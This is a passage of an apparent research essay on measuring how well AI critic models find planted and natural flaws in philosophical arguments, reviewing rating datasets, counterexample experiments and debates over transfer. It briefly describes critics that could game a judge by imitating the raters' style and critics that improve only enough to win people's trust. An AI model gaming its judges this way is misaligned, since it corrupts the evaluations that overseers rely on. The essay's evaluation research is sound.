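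A few hundred natural flaws can be enough to rank critics if every critic reads the same texts. For example, if one critic's recall is really 10 points higher than another's and the two disagree on 30% of the flaws, about 230 natural flaws give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is better to test five or six critics than two, because they give 10 or 15 pairs to compare instead of one. At least one critic should have trained on planted flaws and at least one should not, because OpenAI's planted test went wrong in that comparison.

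The developer should then report:

- recall on planted and on natural flaws, by type, with intervals and with the same grader for both;
- the planted score reweighted to the natural mix, and the share of natural flaws that belong to no planted type;
- the order of the critics on each kind of flaw, and how many pairs changed places;
- false alarms on passages that both experts consider sound;
- how the natural flaws came to light, and how often the experts agreed about them.

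If the reweighted planted score matches the natural recall, the mix of flaw types explains the original gap. If it is still much higher, as it would be for the database checker, either the planted flaws are too easy or the natural labels are wrong, and rereading the missed flaws should show which. To test the failure claim, the developer can check whether a critic that did badly on a type of planted flaw also did badly on natural flaws of that type. All of this depends on experts agreeing about what counts as a natural flaw, which they may not do for philosophical arguments.

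## Planting flaws in philosophical arguments

A researcher who plants flaws in philosophical arguments can still prove that a step is invalid, because logic works the same way in philosophy as in other subjects. But the researcher can seldom prove that a premise is false, because philosophers' disagreements are usually about premises.

Take a short argument against moral responsibility:

1. If the past and the laws of nature fix what a person does, that person could not have done otherwise.
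2. A person is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.
3. The past and the laws of nature fix everything that anyone does.
4. So nobody is responsible for anything.

The conclusion follows from the premises. To plant an invalid step, the researcher changes premise 2 to "A person is responsible for an action if they could have done otherwise." The conclusion no longer follows, because the premises now allow people to be responsible on other grounds. For example, if the past fixed everything and people were responsible for whatever they did willingly, every premise would be true and the conclusion false. A philosopher can check that the step is invalid without having any view about free will.

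The original premise 2 is harder to label. Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 with the case of a man who does what he wants, unaware that someone stood ready to force him if he hesitated. Philosophers have argued about such cases ever since. If a researcher inserted premise 2 into an essay and recorded it as false, a critic would lose a point for accepting something that many specialists believe.

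Even the invalid step is open to some doubt, because "if" often means "only if" in conversation, as when a parent says that a child can have dessert if the peas are gone. A charitable reader may take the edited premise that way and find the argument valid. The researcher can rule out that reading by adding "and perhaps in other cases too", but this makes the flaw easier to spot. Philosophers habitually read charitably, so a researcher planting flaws in philosophical arguments has to make them more obvious to be equally sure they are flaws.

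Formal problems avoid the difficulty because every answer can be judged by logic alone. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) generated 383 formally specified reasoning problems, gave them to 38 models, and checked whether each wrong answer was one that a theory of human reasoning predicts people will give. In more capable models, a larger share of the errors matched the predicted human fallacies. If this also holds for essays, realistic planted errors should increasingly resemble mistakes that people find tempting, such as the swapped "if".

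### Mill and the word "desirable"

Philosophers also dispute whether many of the famous mistakes in textbooks are mistakes, which makes the history of philosophy a less reliable source of natural flaws than it looks.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is desirable. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, he argued, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Many students have since been taught the passage as a standard example of a fallacy.

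Mill's defenders reply that Mill never made this inference. He had already warned that questions about ultimate ends do not allow proof in the ordinary sense. On their reading, his comparison with sight is about where evidence comes from, not about what the word means. Only sight can tell us what is visible, and only our desires can tell us what is worth desiring. One can reject that claim, but it doesn't depend on two meanings of a word.

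A few lines later, Mill argues that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Critics call this a slide from each to all, like the one planted in Singer's argument. When a correspondent asked about it in 1868, Mill replied that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good and B's is a good, the sum of these goods must be a good. The step is harmless on that reading, so even asking him did not produce an admitted error.

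Nobody can score a critic on the original passage, because Moore and the passage's defenders disagree about whether it contains an equivocation. A model has also probably read Moore's objection many times and could repeat it without following the argument.

A researcher can get a usable flaw out of the case by writing the disputed reading into the text:

- *Flawed version.* To be visible is to be able to be seen, and likewise to be desirable is to be able to be desired. People desire happiness, so happiness is desirable. We ought to pursue whatever is desirable, so we ought to pursue happiness.
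- *Clean twin.* That people desire something is some evidence that it is worth desiring. People desire happiness, so there is some evidence that happiness is worth desiring.

The flawed version explicitly defines "desirable". If the word keeps that meaning, the last sentence implies that we should pursue anything people are able to desire, including cruelty. If its meaning changes to "worth desiring", the conclusion no longer follows. Moore could accept the label, and so could Mill's defenders, because it doesn't depend on what Mill meant.

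### Rating critiques instead of arguments

Another approach is to leave the argument unlabelled and judge the criticism. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* for what they call conceptual questions. People can make progress on these by weighing arguments, though no one can look up the answers and there is no accepted method for settling them.

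Planting flaws in philosophical arguments relies on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Bob could object that it clashes with our intuitions about cases in which one person must die to save five, or that it breaks down if the universe contains infinite amounts of wellbeing. Both objections are sensible, but the one about intuitions is more central, and the one about infinity is easier to make rigorous. If Alice has restricted the theory to finite worlds, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree on all of this.

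The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, which Cooper and colleagues call positions. They adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Others came from philosophy students' coursework. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had some models write many critiques and other models judge them, then picked from those on which the best judges disagreed. They also included some that the judges had praised, rightly or wrongly.

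Each rater scores a critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique has nothing to do with criticising the position |
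| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The product of strength and centrality measures how far the critique refutes the position. A product of 0.25 means a reader who had found the position fully convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence. The rater starts the overall score from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

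The scoring rules rate a critique's correctness and strength separately. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength, so a critic gets credit for a sound objection even when it also makes bad ones. A critique earns no strength for reporting that most philosophers reject a view, or for complaining that a position doesn't justify its claims without naming an unjustified claim. If a position is ambiguous, the rater mainly considers the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Moore's objection to Mill would probably lose marks under this rule, because the reading Mill's defenders give is at least plausible.

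### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the positions concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the claim, usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty, an "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

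On this view, both premises are factual, since premise 1 is that someone holds certain beliefs and premise 2 is that those beliefs are true. The argument is clearly valid.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports a belief, so somebody who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept it. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects to premise 2, which is a moral claim because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

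Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9 and full marks for correctness. It reasoned that premise 1 is factual in form but brings in moral content through the belief it reports. Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Worked examples made models reason longer and avoid some of these errors.

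According to both critiques, the argument is valid but fails to bridge the gap, so they would get the same mark on a test of detection. They differ only in where they locate the fault. The three raters placed it in the same premise, which shows that philosophers can sometimes agree on where a fault lies even when they disagree about much else in the subject. However, the fault isn't an admitted error, since Mark Nelson presented the argument in a 1995 article as a genuine case of deriving values from facts.

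### How far the raters agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the others each rated a smaller share. To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers took a weighted average of the differences between them, with half of the weight usually on the overall score. A result of 0 means identical ratings. The table shows how far each of three colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-5, differed from Cooper's first ratings:

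| Colleague | Critiques rated by both | Colleague's difference | GPT-5's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

People agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but not by a wide margin, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

The researchers also ran a test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours in meetings, and also in writing. They had agreed to change a rating only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169.

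The vast majority of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct, which is what the project had hoped for. Three disagreements stayed large:

- The raters read one text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
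- A position claimed that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only active interference can. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Its overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found the example.
- A position argued that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic mix. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live, and its scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree whether anyone who wrote the position must already have considered that point.

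The figures after discussion are somewhat inflated because each rater's own scores are included in the average. The raters are also a few people who worked on or advised the same project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have given different results. Raters disagreed more often about what a text meant than about philosophy, so anyone planting flaws can avoid much of the disagreement by choosing texts that state their conclusion and background assumptions.

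### How the models ranked

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same position was better. When a model put a pair in the wrong order, it lost the difference between the two human scores, so confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one cost more than confusing two middling ones. A judge that guesses loses about half of the total difference, and this gives a rough conversion of the scores into percentages:

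| Judge | Average loss | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

The ranking broadly follows the models' general ability, and newer and larger models usually do better. The uncertainty on each loss is around 0.02, so the top few models are effectively tied. Because the comparison uses only Cooper's ratings, it measures how well a model predicts one careful philosopher's judgments.

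A judge model might also rank many pairs correctly by recognising who wrote the critiques, not by assessing their quality. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that scoring well this way would not be hard. Their raters could not see the sources either, but could often guess when a model had written a critique. Training a critic against such a judge could teach it to imitate the researchers' prose, much as a critic trained on planted flaws may learn the planter's style.

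The mix of good and bad critiques also makes it hard for models to beat a judge that gives every critique the average overall score, which is a little over 0.3. Only a few of the leading models did so on squared error, so Cooper and colleagues prefer to compare rankings.

### What ratings can and cannot replace

A researcher who plants a flaw labels the text once and can then score any number of critiques against that label, whereas rating critiques requires a new judgement for each one. Cooper and colleagues spent an average of 5 to 15 minutes on each short example.

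Raters can judge complaints that nobody foresaw, such as the roughly 441 in Litvak's test that matched no planted error. At ten minutes each, one philosopher could rate that many in about 74 hours. Raters can also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a critique of a disputed premise, whereas a planted flaw is only scored as found or missed.

Ratings cannot measure recall, because a good score for an objection doesn't show whether the critic overlooked a better one. Suppose a critic reads the flawed version of Mill's argument and fairly objects that people sometimes desire things other than happiness. A rater might give this objection 0.3, but only the record of the planted flaw shows that the critic missed the change in the meaning of "desirable". A developer could measure both how much a critic finds and how much of its criticism is worth reading by planting one provable flaw in each text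 and having philosophers rate the critic's other comments.

### Counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers test a definition by looking for a case that it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tests the idea that justice means paying back debts by asking whether one should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model invent a counterexample to a definition and another copy repair the definition, then repeated the process.

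They used 20 concepts: ten nouns such as "friend", "game" and "weed", and ten verbs such as "to lie" and "to forgive". The philosopher Daniel Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, six times per concept, which produced 1,200 counterexamples. A longer experiment mixed models from three companies over 50 rounds.

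A definition with a genuine counterexample has a natural flaw, so the researchers needed to know which counterexamples were genuine. Opus 4.5 judged them all, and five people trained in the field (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) judged a sample of 60. On average, the people accepted 32% of the sample as genuine, while Opus accepted 60%.

Five people each judged 60 counterexamples, which gives 300 pairs of one human verdict and one Opus verdict. The totals imply that Opus accepted the counterexample in 180 of these pairs, and that the person rejected it in 96 of those 180. So if a developer rewarded a critic whenever Opus accepted its counterexample, a philosopher would disagree with more than half of the rewards. Opus rejected the counterexample in only 12 of the 96 pairs where the person accepted it. Opus also wrote the counterexamples, which may have made it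 more lenient.

The human verdicts are uncertain too, since any two people agreed on 57% to 78% of the items. Some of that agreement is chance, so Drucker and Mahowald also report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, which is fairly low, and was 0.42 between Opus and the majority human verdict. Opus therefore ranked the counterexamples about as a philosopher would, but used a much lower standard for accepting them.

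The judges agreed on some cases. One starting definition made a game an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Everyone rejected a counterexample about rural neighbours who live two miles apart, because two miles can count as close in the countryside. Other cases split the judges. One counterexample to a later definition of "game" described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, citing developmental psychologists and ordinary usage, but four of the five people denied that this was a game. In a proposed counterexample to a definition of "to accuse", a mother tells a child "You left the milk out again". Three people thought it showed the definition was wrong, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

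Opus judged 69% of the first counterexamples in each chain valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from later rounds. In the longer experiment, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their rated accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models were repairing problems that did not exist. The instructions always told the model to produce a counterexample, which may have made this worse. As with the database questions, a model that expects a flaw will report one even in sound work.

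A researcher can plant a flaw in a definition by editing it so that it gets an agreed case wrong. For example, the definition "To lie is to say something one believes false, in order to deceive the listener" can be edited by deleting the last part. An actor who says on stage "I am the king of Denmark" then counts as a liar, though nobody thinks actors lie in this way. The original definition is disputed, since some philosophers hold that a witness who tells a blatant falsehood, expecting no one to believe it, is still lying. But the objection about the actor applies only to the edited definition, so a researcher can score the critic on it without deciding whether the witness lies.

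### Does skill carry over to philosophy?

Labels are scarce in philosophy, so a developer may want to train a critic on planted flaws in mathematics and code and then use it on philosophical arguments. People disagree about whether that would work.

Philosophical arguments are hard to check, as Joe Carlsmith explains in an April 2025 essay on using AI to do AI safety research. In some fields, researchers can check work against a number that goes up or down, and in the sciences they can run experiments or check proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they rely mainly on thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith believes that people get some signal from thinking and arguing, but rates their record in these fields as fairly weak because disagreements there are widespread and persistent.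 *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that on some research tasks without clear criteria, human judgement is systematically flawed as well as noisy. A critic trained to please such judges would learn to repeat their mistakes.

Supporters of transfer argue that careful reasoning works much the same way in every field. Someone who learned in mathematics to check whether an argument confuses "if" with "only if" can make the same check in an argument about free will. Likewise, a model could learn to recognise ways of misleading a reader on questions with known answers, then apply that skill to questions without them. Supporters cite humans as an example. Evolution selected our ancestors for practical success, not for being right about free will, yet it made us far better at philosophy than chimpanzees. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI,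 makes a related argument in *Can AI do philosophy?* People presumably know some things about philosophy, and a model can plausibly imitate whatever allows them to know these things.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about decision theory and the nature of philosophy, regards automating philosophy as one of the hardest problems in AI safety. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the worry that AI systems' philosophical judgement must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. People who share this worry argue that philosophical reasoning may partly require a kind of thinking that empirical problems never exercise. They also argue that philosophy may mislead people in ways that no one would discover by studying errors in other fields. Developers cannot simply train on philosophical examples, because nobody has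 a list of which philosophical arguments are good and which are manipulative.

The vivid comparison in the argument about freedom may be an example, because its force depends on whether readers share an intuition, unlike an error in a proof. Another would be a definition whose wording assumes an answer to the question without saying so.

The evolutionary argument shows that some transfer is possible, but not how much. The persistent disagreement Carlsmith describes suggests that, even in humans, the skills that built engineering and science only partly carry over to philosophy. A critic could also improve just enough to persuade people to trust it. Forethought has asked whether people could tell if an AI were better at philosophy than any of them.

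The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. Cooper and colleagues found that models that were better in general were also better at judging philosophical critiques, which is evidence for transfer. But letting a model reason at length before answering helped little. Of ten models tested both with and without this option, or in two closely related versions, six did slightly better with it, three did slightly worse and one did the same, with no difference larger than 0.015. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the differences are within the margin of error and no one tested the effect of the training separately. The two best judges, GPT-5 and o3-pro, were also built to reason at length.

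Opinions of the models have also changed. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, and none was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They complained that the models were neutral and passive, and one called them "cowardly". This was partly a complaint that the models would not commit to a criticism, which is a different fault from failing to see one. A year later, Carlsmith judged the leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

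### The missing study

No published study appears to have planted flaws in philosophical arguments and tested the same critics on naturally occurring flaws. Xi and colleagues planted flaws in machine-learning papers, and the collection by Recchia and colleagues has no philosophy dataset.

The closest work is *Session 26*, an informal web report from a series in which the same models judged sets of arguments of varying quality. In an earlier session, the models unanimously accepted a set with no planted flaws. When one argument in a set contained a planted error, 65% of the models flagged it. Some of the others objected instead to an argument identical to one that the models had accepted in the earlier session. The report treats this as legitimate philosophical disagreement, but these models may instead have been reacting to the change in setting. The test had no natural flaws to compare with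 the planted one.

A proper study would start with text from several sources. Encyclopedia articles are convenient, and *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a benchmark built from the standard arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. But models know those arguments and their standard criticisms well, so the researchers should also use student essays and new arguments that philosophers write for the study.

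They would then plant two groups of flaws and report the results separately. The first group would contain errors that anyone can demonstrate from the text, such as a reversed conditional, a shift from "each" to "all", or a word that the text explicitly uses in two senses. The second would contain premises that had been strengthened or stripped of a condition, where it is a matter of judgement whether the change is a flaw. A combined score would not distinguish a critic that misses errors from one that disagrees with the label on a disputed premise.

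#### Labelling by several philosophers

At least five philosophers with different specialities, from more than one tradition, should label each text. A phenomenologist and a logician may disagree about what makes an argument good, and a label that only one school accepts reflects that school's standards rather than the quality of the argument.

Each philosopher would first read the edited text without knowing what had changed and mark any step that fails. They would then see both versions and decide whether the edit made the argument worse. The researchers would keep a flaw if at least four of the five said the argument got worse. Some of the edits should be harmless rewordings, because people who know a text has been edited may find fault with any change. If each philosopher independently rejected harmless edits half the time, about 19% of those edits would still get at least four votes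 against them. A high pass rate for harmless edits would therefore show that the vote is too lenient.

If five philosophers each spent 15 minutes on each of 300 texts, labelling would take 375 hours. A funded project could afford that, which is probably the main reason to prefer short arguments to whole articles.

The researchers would pair each edited text with its original. The original would still contain disputed premises, so they should count a false alarm only when the critic claims that the unedited step is invalid. If the critic objects to a disputed premise that appears in both versions, the raters would judge the objection and could score it on the dimensions that Cooper and colleagues use.

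#### Errors that philosophers have admitted

For natural flaws, the researchers need cases in which the author agreed that a particular step failed. An author's change of mind is not enough. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson long held that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but argued in 2008 that the bystander may not. Many philosophers still think her earlier verdict was right, so it cannot serve as a known error.

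C. S. Lewis's *Miracles* is a better case because its two editions are something like a natural pair, with a confusion in one and a repair in the other. In the first edition (1947), Lewis argued that if nature explains all our thoughts, they have irrational causes, and so we have no reason to trust them. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in a 1948 debate that a cause can be non-rational, as a physical event is, without being irrational, as a prejudice is. Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, though he changed much more than that one step.

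There are few famous cases of naturally occurring flaws, and models have read about them, so most of the natural set would have to come from drafts. Philosophers routinely revise papers after comments from colleagues and referees, and many could supply both a draft with a step they now accept is wrong and the corrected version. Students could do the same with essays they revised after a tutorial. Each author should privately write down exactly what was wrong before seeing any critic's output.

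These flaws would still be a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and the author was willing to admit. Comparing them with errors that all the philosophers recognize but the author doesn't accept would show whether admission makes a difference.

#### Results for and against transfer

The critics should include three copies of one base model: one trained on planted flaws in mathematics and code, one trained on planted flaws in philosophy, and one trained on neither. They should also include a strong general-purpose model, to test whether the special training is worth the trouble. All the critics would read the same texts with the same instructions.

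The case for transfer from fields with clear answers would be stronger if the critic trained on mathematics and code found clearly more of the admitted errors than the untrained copy, with no more false alarms on the corrected versions. The gain should cover shifts of meaning as well as invalid steps, because logic is common to all fields and a gain on invalid steps alone would fit both sides of the dispute.

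The result would count against transfer if training on mathematics and code improved a critic's scores on planted flaws in philosophy but not on admitted errors, or if the critic found more errors only by objecting more often. If a second critic, trained on planted philosophical flaws, succeeded where the first critic failed, this would suggest that philosophy has its own kinds of errors and that models can learn to find them. If neither critic improved on the admitted errors, either planting doesn't work in philosophy or the planted flaws were unlike the ones philosophers make, and the researchers would have to read the missed errors to tell which.

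The study would also show whether planted and admitted errors rank the critics in the same order.

If the study used 100 admitted errors and the two critics disagreed on 30% of them, it would often miss differences smaller than about 15 percentage points. Finding no difference with a set that small would be weak evidence against transfer, so the researchers should state beforehand how large a gain they would consider worthwhile.
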